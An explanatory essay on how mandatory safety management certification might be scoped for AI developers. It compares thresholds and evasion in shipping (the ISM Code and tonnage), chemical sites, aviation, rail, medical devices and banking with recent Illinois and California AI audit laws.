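# Scope Rules for Mandatory Safety Management Certification of AI Developers

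## What safety management certification is and what a scope rule must settle

In safety management certification, an authorised outside body examines an organisation's safety management system, meaning its documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, checking that the controls work and correcting failures. If the system meets a standard, the body issues a certificate, which expires after a time and which the body can withdraw. In some industries, the law requires organisations to hold this certificate in order to operate. Such a law needs a scope rule, which says who and what the law applies to. Anyone who wants compulsory certification for developers of AI models therefore has to write one.

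Merchant shipping is a good first example because one short text, the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, sets out both the system and the certificates. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code.

### How shipping came to certify management

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987) reports 193 deaths. Water had rushed in through the bow loading doors, yet the UK told IMO it had found no fundamental fault in the ship's design. Other accident inquiries at the time also found major errors by management. Late in 1987, IMO's Assembly asked for guidelines on how companies should run passenger ferries, on board and ashore.

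*Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) finds from IMO's records that the path from the Herald to the ISM Code was slower and less direct than the usual account suggests. The UK wanted every ferry to carry a book of operating instructions and every owner to name a person ashore to monitor safety. It put both requirements into its own law in 1988. The proposals stalled at IMO, although the United States and the Soviet Union supported them and wanted them to cover all ships. The 1989 guidelines were voluntary and left out the requirement to name a person ashore.

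Another ferry, the Scandinavian Star, caught fire in 1990. The official inquiry recommended that the guidelines become compulsory and that flag states, the countries where ships are registered, verify compliance. The Nordic governments drafted a new chapter for SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Japan and Greece objected that SOLAS deals with ships and should not regulate private shipping companies, and Greece doubted that a flag state could certify a company based in another country. These objections delayed the project, but IMO adopted the Code in 1993, and a treaty conference voted in 1994 to make it compulsory. The treaty's first deadline for ships was 1 July 1998.

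Sharma credits the Scandinavian Star fire, more than the Herald disaster, with making the rules compulsory. The dates support this, since governments that rejected the British proposals in 1989 accepted them in 1991. Sharma also suggests that the rules could not have become mandatory without the fire. That is harder to establish, because by late 1990 IMO's environment committee was already asking for mandatory management rules for oil tankers, and many shipping companies were adopting the ISO 9000 quality standards.

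### What the system contains

Under the Code, as IMO publishes it, a company begins with a policy that states how it will meet the Code's safety and environmental objectives. Companies often do this badly. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands' *ISM Safety Management System Reviews* (2026) reports that the registry's reviewers keep receiving long-winded manuals that are "well-meaning but aspirational-only" and assign no tasks.

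The company also writes down who manages, performs and checks any work that affects safety. It names at least one designated person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management (the British idea of 1988). The system has to state clearly that the ship's master has overriding authority to make decisions on safety and pollution.

The company must then assess every risk it has identified to its ships, its people and the environment, and set up safeguards. On a ferry, for example, one hazard is sailing with the bow doors open. One safeguard is a written procedure under which a named crew member closes the doors and an officer confirms that they are closed. Another is a warning light on the bridge, which the UK advised ferry owners to fit after the Herald disaster. Under the Code, the company should also identify equipment whose sudden failure could create a hazard and test it regularly,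 including standby equipment. Crew members need training in their part of these procedures and tests. The Cayman registry expects the company to brief the master in person and does not accept a signature on a manual as proof that the master has understood it.

Some hazards will get past the safeguards, so the company plans for emergencies and runs drills. The crew reports accidents, hazardous situations and "non-conformities", which are observed failures to meet a requirement. If a ship sails without anyone confirming that the bow doors are shut, that is a non-conformity even if they were shut. The company investigates each report and takes corrective action, including steps to prevent a recurrence.

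The company audits itself on board and ashore at least once every twelve months. If the company is large enough, the auditors are independent of the area they audit. Managers of that area must correct any problems the auditors find, and the company periodically reviews the whole system.

The Code leaves the choice of controls to the company and doesn't specify technical designs, such as how to build a bow door. Auditors therefore largely compare the company's conduct with its own written procedures. This approach lets the same text apply to tanker operators and ferry lines, but a company can keep thorough records on the hazards it identified and still miss one that sinks a ship. Both the flexibility and the risk of missed hazards carry over to AI, where experts still disagree about which controls work.

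### The two certificates

The company and each of its ships hold separate certificates.

| | Document of Compliance | Safety Management Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The company, for the ship types listed on it | One ship |
| Longest term | Five years | Five years |
| Checks during the term | Every year, within three months either side of the anniversary | At least one; if only one in five years, between the second and third anniversaries |
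| Interim version | Up to 12 months, for a new company or a new ship type | Up to 6 months, with a possible 6 more, for a new ship, a ship new to the company or a change of flag |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The company does not request the annual check, or there is evidence of a major non-conformity | The same grounds, applied to the ship's own check, or withdrawal of the company's document |

A major non-conformity is a deviation that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction. The term also covers a failure to implement a requirement of the Code effectively and systematically.

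The flag state is responsible for both certificates. It can issue them itself, authorise a "recognised organisation" to do so, or ask another government. Australia's regulator, AMSA, leaves both certificates to recognised organisations. The UK does most of the work itself, under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's instructions to its surveyors, *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (2023).

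A ship cannot hold a full certificate until its company has its own document. If the company loses that document, which can result from a single finding in its office ashore, every ship that depends on it loses its certificate too. In the UK, those ships can then be detained if the agency thinks the company cannot operate without serious danger to life, property or the environment. An officer may also suspend the company's operations until the danger has passed or the company holds a valid document again.

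Such a heavy sanction is awkward for small faults, and the scheme also has milder measures. UK surveyors who find too many non-conformities at a first audit can issue a three-month certificate and return later. Under the international guidelines that accompany the Code, corrective action should normally take no more than three months. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, asks in *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026) for extensions where a spare part or the ship's route makes three months impractical.

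Under the Code, the certificate, called the Document of Compliance, is evidence only that the company "is capable of complying". It does not show that the company complies day to day, and regulators know this. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), by an outside panel of four experts, called for more uniform application and enforcement, and includes an annex on accidents in which companies had implemented their systems poorly. In June 2025, governments agreed to rewrite the guidelines on implementing the Code, as IMO's *MSC 110th session* records. ICS reports that the Code itself was widely regarded as fit for purpose, though shipowners have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

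### How certification differs from approval, licensing, audit and disclosure

Product approval assesses the product itself. A UK passenger ship has a yearly survey for its passenger safety certificate, separate from the audit of its management. A sound ship that is carelessly managed could pass the survey and fail the audit. Under product approval for AI, someone would test a model and decide whether the developer may release it. Management system certification would examine how the developer chooses its tests, who sees the results, and who has the authority to stop a release.

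A licence is permission to be in the business, and it can depend on ownership, finances or the character of the directors. Compulsory certification has much the same effect, since a company cannot operate without the certificate, but the grounds for refusal are narrower. In practice, certification can take on conditions more typical of a licence. The Cayman registry expects a shipping company to show capital reserves and a physical office, while the Code refers more generally to adequate resources and shore-based support. ICS wants flag states to stop adding requirements that the Code does not contain. The same dispute would probably arise in an AI scheme, with certifiers adding conditions they think sensible and developers objecting that these amount to licensing.

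An audit is an independent check of practice against stated requirements. A shipping company's certificate depends on its yearly audit, but not on the company's internal audits. A legislature could require AI developers only to undergo an outside audit, leaving the regulator or the public to react to the findings. A disclosure requirement is less demanding still, because the developer only has to publish or file information, and nobody has to find its arrangements adequate before it continues.

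### Training compute and frontier models

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, computers run the model on huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion parameters, all in use at every step, trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. The US state laws on frontier AI define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Elsewhere, the term loosely means a model near the current best.

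Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy that rule-makers use because they can observe it more easily than the risk they care about. Tonnage is also a proxy, but it changes only when someone rebuilds the ship. A finished AI model's capabilities change when a user gives it new tools, a tester finds a better way to prompt it, or it gets more inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs), even though its training compute stays the same.

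### The choices in a scope rule

Regulated Australian vessels of 500 gross tons and over need ISM certification for overseas voyages. This rule depends on several decisions, and anyone writing a rule for AI developers would have to make each of them too.

The drafter of a scope rule first decides what it covers and who bears the duty. The ISM Code puts the duty on "the Company", defined as the shipowner or whoever has taken over responsibility for operating the ship, so that a chain of managers and charterers cannot keep passing it to one another. The 2024 experts' study suggested updating this definition to fit modern corporate structures. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) resisted, partly because other regulations now use the same definition. AI development can also involve a chain of companies, where one trains a model, a second modifies it and a third sells the product.

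The drafter must then choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. These are separate decisions, and arguing over whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations is pointless if operations are the wrong thing to measure. The drafter must also decide how to count, including whether abandoned training runs count towards the total and whether a subsidiary's work counts as its parent's. These choices can matter as much as the threshold. Next come exemptions, perhaps for academic research, and each one gives other developers a reason to make themselves look exempt.

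Rules for entering and leaving a certification scheme are easy to forget. In shipping, a new company can operate for up to a year on an interim document if it has a plan for meeting the full Code. Under the UK's instructions, a ship type is removed from a company's document if the company has not operated that type for two years. An AI rule has to specify what happens to a developer that comes into scope halfway through a training run, and to one whose leading model is ordinary three years later.

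Last, someone must have the power to change the rule. The European Union made the ISM Code compulsory for passenger car ferries on regular services to its ports in July 1996, nine years after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency records. The worldwide treaty requirement took eleven years. Even the current rewrite of the guidelines, which does not change the Code itself, began in July 2026 and has a target date of 2028, according to the *Brief* (2026) from ABS, the American classification society. If a number is fixed in a statute, only the legislature can change it. A regulator with delegated power can act sooner, but this makes the rule somewhat less predictable for companies.

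### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers companies that do not pose the risk it is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it leaves out companies that do. Nearly every threshold based on a proxy is both to some degree.

Suppose there are ten AI developers, ranked from first to tenth on some measure of size. The first, second, fourth and seventh do work that could cause a disaster. Certification costs each developer $2 million a year. It prevents expected harm worth $5 million a year at each hazardous developer and none at the others. These figures are invented. The last column repeats the calculation with a benefit of $3 million instead of $5 million.

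| Developers covered | Hazardous ones covered | Covered needlessly | Hazardous ones missed | Net gain at $5 million | Net gain at $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 2 | 1 | 2 | $4 million | $0 |
| Top five | 3 | 2 | 1 | $5 million | –$1 million |
| Top seven | 4 | 3 | 0 | $6 million | –$2 million |

The widest rule does best under the larger benefit, even though three of the seven companies it binds gain nothing from certification. Under the smaller benefit, the narrowest rule does best but only breaks even. People who agree about which companies are hazardous can therefore still want different thresholds, because they disagree about how much harm certification prevents.

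Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A measure that identified exactly the four hazardous developers would yield $12 million in the first case and $4 million in the second, more than the drafter can get in either case by adjusting the threshold.

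## Learning from the scope rules of other industries

Shipping, chemicals, aviation, rail, medical devices and banking all have rules that determine which companies must run a formal system for managing risk. The rules use different criteria, from the size of a ship to the stated purpose of a device. Some regimes issue a certificate, while others only require the system and leave the regulator to inspect it. In all of them, a company can avoid the requirement by changing whatever the rule measures, so how well the rule works depends largely on whether that change makes anyone safer.

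### Ships: size and type

Under SOLAS, a passenger ship on international voyages needs ISM certification whatever its size, while a cargo ship needs it only from 500 gross tonnage. According to Transport Canada's *Domestic Vessel Regulatory Oversight Programs*, the requirement took effect in two stages. Passenger ships, oil and chemical tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and high-speed cargo craft had to comply by 1 July 1998, and other cargo ships and mobile offshore drilling units by 1 July 2002. Older ships got no exemption at either date. The order seems to reflect possible harm, since ships carrying people, oil or gas went first.

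The Code covers a passenger ship "whatever its size", but whether a ship counts as a passenger ship depends on a second threshold, the number of passengers it carries. *Regulation (EC) No 336/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which applies the Code within the EU, defines a passenger ship as one carrying more than 12 passengers, not counting crew and infants under one, and any other ship as a cargo ship. A vessel of 400 gross tonnage with 12 passengers therefore falls below the tonnage limit for cargo ships, but a thirteenth passenger would bring it into scope on an international voyage.

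The regulation exempts warships and other state ships on non-commercial service, fishing vessels, ships without engines and wooden ships of primitive build. It also exempts pleasure yachts, unless they have a crew and carry more than 12 passengers commercially. Passenger ships that stay in the two most sheltered classes of sea area are exempt too, except ro-ro ferries, which vehicles drive on and off. Low risk cannot explain every exemption, because fishing is one of the most dangerous occupations.

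SOLAS applies the Code only to international voyages, but the EU also applied it to domestic ones and gave ships not already covered until 24 March 2008 to comply. A member state that finds parts of the Code impractical for domestic ships can replace five of its paragraphs, including those on crew, documents and internal checks, with measures that achieve the same objectives. The EU then has six months to reject the replacement. India's Ministry of Ports, Shipping and Waterways proposes a lighter certificate for domestic vessels in its draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety Management) Rules, 2026* (2026). The rules would cover vessels of 500 gross tonnage or more but check their companies once, in the middle of the certificate's five-year term, instead of every year.

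Some rules allow case-by-case exemptions. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Marine Orders Part 58* (2002) let an official exempt a ship or company from a requirement that would be "unreasonable or impracticable" for it, if doing so did not breach the treaty.

The legal texts give no reason for choosing 500, but it was a convenient figure because other duties already began there. According to Barnes's *The tonnage game*, a UK-registered ship above 500 gross tonnage on international voyages needs a safety management certificate, certificates for safety equipment and construction, and a document on minimum safe manning, among other documents. *Short study on the 1969 TM Convention's impacts on crew well-being* (2012), written by Raphael Baumler of the World Maritime University for the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues that rule-makers use tonnage because they can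 read it off an existing certificate, and that they seldom ask whether it suits the purpose. For rules on ballast water, for instance, Baumler would measure the capacity of the ballast tanks.

Gross tonnage measures volume, despite its name. The 1969 tonnage convention takes the volume V of all enclosed spaces in cubic metres and applies a formula:

gross tonnage = V × (0.2 + 0.02 log10 V)

A ship reaches 500 gross tonnage at about 1,880 cubic metres of enclosed volume. Cabins and engine rooms count the same as cargo holds, but containers stacked on an open deck do not count.

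Shipowners and designers have adapted to the tonnage thresholds. Barnes describes "paragraph ships", named after the paragraphs of the regulations, which measure 199, 299, 499 or 1,599 gross tonnage to stay just below a stricter set of rules. He reports that freight rates for ships of 1,599 and 1,600 gross tonnage could differ by as much as 20%, though he doesn't say who calculated this. Yacht builders also keep their yachts under a threshold. According to Boat International's *500gt superyachts design challenges*, most yachts under 500 gross tonnage are around 45 metres long, but some builders manage 50 metres or more.

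This is good evidence that owners keep ships below tonnage limits, but much weaker evidence that they do so to avoid ISM certification in particular. Several other duties also begin at 500 gross tonnage, and the Code can't explain the clusters at 199 and 299, which are well below its threshold.

Barnes thinks paragraph ships are not unsafe. Baumler is more worried about how tonnage rules affect ship design generally. An owner who wants a lower tonnage without losing cargo space has to cut space that earns no money, so crews get smaller cabins and tighter engine rooms, where repairs and firefighting are harder. Ships also sit lower in the water. Fees based on tonnage encourage the same designs, so safety thresholds are only partly to blame. Baumler concedes that nobody has measured the lost crew space comprehensively, and the union federation that paid for the study has an interest in roomier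 ships.

The Suez Canal is an older and clearer case. Its 1873 toll rules did not count cargo space in raised sections above the main deck. Barnes recounts that the Doxford shipyard began building "turret ships" with such a section in 1892 and built about 176 of them. The toll measure changed in 1911, and construction stopped.

One response is to let an official disregard the measure. A US rule for small passenger vessels, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets the head of the Coast Guard decide that gross tonnage "is not a valid criterion" and tell the owner which regulations apply instead. An owner who gets a large vessel under the tonnage limit therefore cannot count on having it regulated as a small one. The U.S. Coast Guard (1998) also consulted on alternative tonnage thresholds, partly to give more weight to safety and operating needs.

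Another shipping rule shows how a drafter might calculate a size limit. The EU makes ships above 5,000 gross tonnage report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the European Commission studied the effect of lowering that threshold to 400. IIMS's *EU assesses potential inclusion of small ships under EU MRV* reports that this would add about 42% more ships but only about 9% more emissions, so the average added ship would emit about a fifth as much as the average ship already covered. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for the ISM limit, which may be because the risk of bad management is much harder to measure than emissions.

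### Chemical sites: quantity of hazard

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU law that followed is now in its third version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. Whether it covers a site depends on how much dangerous material is there, not on the size of the company.

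Each substance or category has two limits. A site that reaches the lower limit is "lower-tier", and one that reaches the higher limit is "upper-tier" and has heavier duties.

| Substance or category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Most acutely toxic category (H1) | 5 | 20 |
| Next most toxic category (H2) | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Petrol and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |
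| Flammable liquids in categories 2 and 3, ordinary storage | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| The same liquids, kept above their boiling point | 10 | 50 |

Substances that are more dangerous per tonne have lower limits. Phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, has an upper limit about 33,000 times lower than petrol's. The last two rows are the most useful for thinking about AI. The liquid is the same in both, but keeping it above its boiling point lowers the upper limit by a factor of a thousand. The directive's limits therefore depend on the conditions of use as well as the substance, though the operator still has a number to check.

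The operator counts the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. A site can therefore be upper-tier even if it is nearly empty on inspection day.

A site might also hold many substances, each a little below its own limit. Seveso III deals with this through an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity q of each substance by its limit Q and adds the results:

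q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

If the sum reaches 1, the site is in the tier whose limits the operator used.

Suppose a site holds 12 tonnes of a substance in category H1 and 100 tonnes of another in H2. The upper-tier limits are 20 and 200 tonnes, so neither substance reaches its limit. But the quantities, each divided by its limit, add up to 12/20 + 100/200 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the site is upper-tier. If the operator cuts the first substance to 9 tonnes, the sum falls to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the site drops to the lower tier.

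The operator doesn't have to count a substance if the amount is at or below 2% of its limit (0.4 tonnes for the upper tier of H1) and it is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site that scores 0.9 on each of the three upper-tier sums stays out of the upper tier, even though a fire there could also release the toxic stock. This makes the addition rule cruder than it first appears, but a single sum would require a judgement about how much poisoning equals how much explosion.

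If a material that the EU's classification system doesn't cover could cause a major accident, it goes provisionally into the category or named substance it most resembles. Someone drafting scope rules for AI would want a similar rule for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

Avoiding the rules seems less harmful at a chemical site than at sea. An operator that cuts its stock from 12 tonnes to 9 to get under a limit keeps less poison on site, which is the purpose of the law. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because smaller stocks can mean more frequent deliveries by road or rail. The limits also apply to each site separately, so a company could split its stock between two sites. That would spread the danger and perhaps make the worst possible accident less severe, but the total stock would be unchanged.

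Operators can also enter or leave scope without changing the chemicals they hold. Seveso III took effect in June 2015 along with a new system for classifying chemicals, which changed how acute toxicity in particular was treated. Some sites could change tier because a substance had moved to a different category.

Seveso III requires operators in both tiers to write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must carry out this policy through a safety management system, while lower-tier operators may use other suitable arrangements. Upper-tier operators must also prepare an emergency plan and submit a safety report, which the authority examines. Operators do not receive a certificate under Seveso III.

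### Aviation: the kind of operation

US aviation law bases its safety management requirements on what an operator does with its aircraft. The rule as it stood in August 2026 is in *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Airlines were covered first, and Vertical Mag's *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators* (2024) dates their obligation to 2018. In April 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), that extended the duty to charter and commuter operators, air tours and some manufacturers.

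NBAA (2024), the trade association for business aviation, put the newly covered operators at almost 1,850 charter and commuter companies and more than 700 air-tour providers. Most of them are far smaller than an airline, but the FAA did not select operators by size. Its *Part 5 FAQ* (2025) describes the focus as organisations "that are paid for aviation services". A company flying its own executives in its own jet is outside the rule, but it would be covered if it sold charter flights, even with the same jet and crew. One argument for the distinction is that people who buy a flight can do little to check the operator, whereas the owner of a jet chooses the pilots.

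This rule has no minimum fleet size or number of flights, so operators can't easily avoid it by staying small. They can still try to avoid it by misdescribing what they do. The FAA has long pursued illegal charters, in which a company disguises a paid flight as a private one, for instance by pretending to lease the aircraft to the passenger.

Whether Part 5 covers a manufacturer depends on which approvals it holds. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate approves its manufacture. Part 5 covers companies that hold both for the same product, and companies that make a product under licence from its designer. It generally also covers a designer that lets another company manufacture its product, so a designer cannot avoid the requirement by handing off production.

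The FAA made one concession to very small operators. If a single pilot performs every function needed for safe operation, 13 provisions of Part 5 do not apply. The pilot does not need a confidential reporting system for employees, a policy on disciplining them, or managers to run the safety system, but still has to identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and monitor safety performance. *Member Update* (2024), from NATA, another aviation trade association, says the FAA acknowledged that parts of its proposal were "impractical or illogical" for a one-person operation.

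This kind of exemption is sensible because it removes only the duties that make no sense without employees. It is also narrow, since an operator with two pilots doesn't qualify. That operator has to rely on Part 5's general requirement that every system be "appropriate to the size, scope, and complexity" of the organisation. This requirement gives inspectors some flexibility but doesn't tell a small charter company how much paperwork will satisfy them.

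Part 5 requires a safety management system but doesn't create a separate certificate for it. For airlines and charter companies, the system is a condition of their operating certificates. Existing charter and air-tour operators must have their systems running and send the FAA a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027. Existing manufacturers had to submit a plan for FAA approval by 28 November 2024 and must put it into effect by the same 2027 deadline.

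The case for judging an operation by its use is especially strong for software. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that nobody can determine whether software is safe without considering the context of its use. Software keeps doing what its programmers specified rather than wearing out like an engine, but that behavior can be dangerous when someone uses it in a setting the programmers did not intend.

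### Railroads: size and record

The US rail rule, 49 CFR Part 271, is unusual because it takes a company's safety record into account. Congress asked for it in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued it in 2020. It requires a "risk reduction program", which is a safety management system under another name.

Part 271 automatically covers the largest freight railroads, called Class I. The class depends on annual revenue, and in 2021 the federal board that defines it raised the threshold to $900 million in 2019 dollars. Smaller freight railroads come under Part 271 only if they volunteer or if the FRA finds their safety performance inadequate. Passenger railroads have a similar rule, Part 270.

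The FRA makes this finding in two steps. Each year it examines the last three full calendar years of data and picks out any railroad that had a worker killed on duty or was at or above the 95th percentile on at least two of three rates: worker injuries, train accidents and violations. It then looks at each of these railroads individually, and the railroad and its employees can comment before the FRA decides. A railroad that the FRA finds inadequate must run the programme for at least five years.

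The second step matters because a small railroad runs so few trains that one bad accident can send its rate to the top of the list, and a dangerous railroad can have three lucky years. The percentile test also compares railroads with each other, so it would keep flagging candidates even if the whole industry became much safer.

A test based on past safety spares small, well-run companies the cost of a safety management system. A railroad can avoid the requirement by having fewer accidents, but also by reporting fewer, since much of the data comes from the railroads. A more basic limitation is that the test usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and a new railroad has no record to examine. Waiting for accidents is tolerable where most are small and fairly frequent. Past safety would be a poor main test for AI developers if the harm in question is a rare catastrophe, though it could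 serve as a supplementary test that covers a small developer after serious incidents.

The FRA approves each railroad's plan and audits the programme, but does not issue a certificate for it. In the EU, by contrast, a train operator needs a safety certificate, and the authority's assessment includes the operator's safety management system.

### Medical devices: stated purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, based on their intended purpose and inherent risks. For software, the class depends mostly on the intended purpose, because a program has no physical contact with the patient and its size is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

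Software that supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The same image-analysis program could therefore fall into different classes depending on whether its maker offers it for sorting minor skin complaints or diagnosing strokes.

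Every manufacturer of medical devices in the EU needs a quality management system, which resembles a safety management system but also covers matters such as design records and suppliers. For devices in class IIa and the higher-risk classes above it, an independent "notified body" must assess the manufacturer before the device can be sold, and the body usually does this by certifying the quality system. Makers of most class I devices, the lowest-risk class, declare their own conformity. A drafter of AI rules could copy this approach of requiring the system of everyone but outside certification only for riskier products.

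The weakness of basing scope on intended purpose is that manufacturers largely determine their own classification. The EU defines intended purpose by the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. A company can market a heart-rate app for "wellness" and stay outside the regulation, even if many customers use it to watch for heart disease. US law reaches somewhat further. The Food and Drug Administration judges intended use by the seller's "objective intent", which it can infer from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as from the label.

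Even the broader test depends on a device having a reasonably definite purpose. A general-purpose AI model may write poetry for one customer and help another design proteins, and its developer can truthfully say that it intended neither use in particular. A scope rule based on purpose alone would probably miss such developers or have to cover all of them.

### Banks: assets and designation

Banks are in one respect the closest of these cases to AI developers, because the danger lies in what the company does with intangible things and in how fast it can grow. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards for capital, liquidity, stress tests and risk management on US bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in total assets.

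Banks near the $50 billion threshold had a reason to stop growing. New York Community Bank kept its assets just below it for several years and told investors it was doing so. As with chemical stocks, staying below the threshold has a benefit, since a smaller bank does less damage if it fails. The example also shows that a single threshold can influence a company's strategy for years.

In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Banks below $100 billion left the regime immediately, and the Federal Reserve could decide which standards to keep for those in between. Supporters argued that the old threshold burdened regional banks whose failure would not threaten the financial system.

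In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories based on total assets and other measures, such as reliance on short-term wholesale funding and cross-border activity. A bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets and low scores on the other measures fell into the category with the lightest requirements.

Silicon Valley Bank was in that category when it failed in March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets, roughly three times as much as at the end of 2019, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that the lighter rules had impeded effective supervision. It is less clear whether the stricter rules would have saved the bank, since supervisors already knew about some of its problems and acted slowly. Regulators also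 averaged a bank's size over four quarters and then phased in new duties, which suits a bank that grows by a few per cent a year much better than one that triples in size.

Dodd-Frank has a second route, under which a council of financial regulators can designate a company that is not a bank if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. This route does not depend on a number. The council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. GE Capital sold off much of its business and got its designation lifted in 2016. MetLife challenged its designation in court and won the same year. By late 2018 the council had released the other two, and no company remained designated.

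Designation can reach a dangerous company that no formula would identify, but it invites litigation and depends on regulators who are willing to use it. Drafters who add this power to an AI rule should therefore be wary of relying on it to make up for a badly chosen threshold.

US supervisors examine a large bank's risk management but do not issue a certificate for it. A bank does need a charter, which is a licence to operate.

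### The rules side by side

| Regime | Thing covered | Measure | Number | Known weakness | Certificate for the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISM Code | Ships and the companies that operate them | Ship type and enclosed volume | Any size above 12 passengers; 500 gross tonnage for cargo ships | Designers shrink enclosed space to stay under tonnage limits | Yes, one for the company and one for each ship |
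| Seveso III (EU) | Chemical sites | Tonnes of hazardous substances, added together | Two limits per substance, such as 5 and 20 tonnes for category H1 | Adds each kind of hazard separately; counts each site alone | No; the authority examines upper-tier safety reports |
| Part 5 (US aviation) | Airlines, charter and tour operators, some manufacturers | Kind of operation or approvals held | None; some relief for one-person operators | Similar private flights fall outside; some operators disguise charters | No; a declaration, an approved plan or a condition of the operating certificate |
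| Part 271 (US rail) | Freight railroads | Revenue, or safety record | Class I status ($900 million in 2019 dollars); or a worker's death or two rates at the 95th percentile, then a review | Acts after harm; depends on honest reporting | No; the FRA approves the plan |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Device manufacturers | Intended purpose and inherent risk | Four classes; outside assessment generally from IIa | The manufacturer states the purpose | Yes, on the usual route for class IIa and above |
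| Dodd-Frank Act (US banks) | Bank holding companies and designated financial firms | Total assets, or designation | $50 billion until 2018, then $250 billion, with discretion from $100 billion | Assets miss some risks; duties lag fast growth; designation is open to challenge | No; supervisors examine the bank |

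## Deciding whether certification should be mandatory for AI developers

No country or US state appears to require developers of general-purpose AI models to get their safety management systems certified. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, and an outside body assesses that system for some biometric products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including testing their models and reporting serious incidents, but don't need a certificate. China makes many providers of public chatbots complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, which is closer to product approval than to certifying a management system.

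### The nearest existing duties

Illinois comes closest to mandatory certification by requiring an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", which it defines by training compute and annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks, including risks from using its own models internally. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework and the related disclosure rules. A company that meets the definition later has 90 days to comply with the audit requirement.

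The auditor must have worked with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, although the developer can require it to work on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them real power. Their role resembles that of the designated person ashore in the ISM Code. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

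The Illinois audit does not lead to a certificate. The Act lists the topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum for how well the developer controls each risk. A developer could therefore get a clean report by following a weak framework, and a developer with a bad report could keep operating. According to the National Law Review, the penalty for failing to obtain an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

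California does not yet require audits of AI developers, but SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The Act lets developers operate in the state without hiring an IVO. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final Act omits the commission.

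A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with Californian law, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit.

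California Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and set a December 2027 deadline for the auditor registry. The order also requested advice on stricter measures, such as placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers and having IVOs verify the developers' safety documents.

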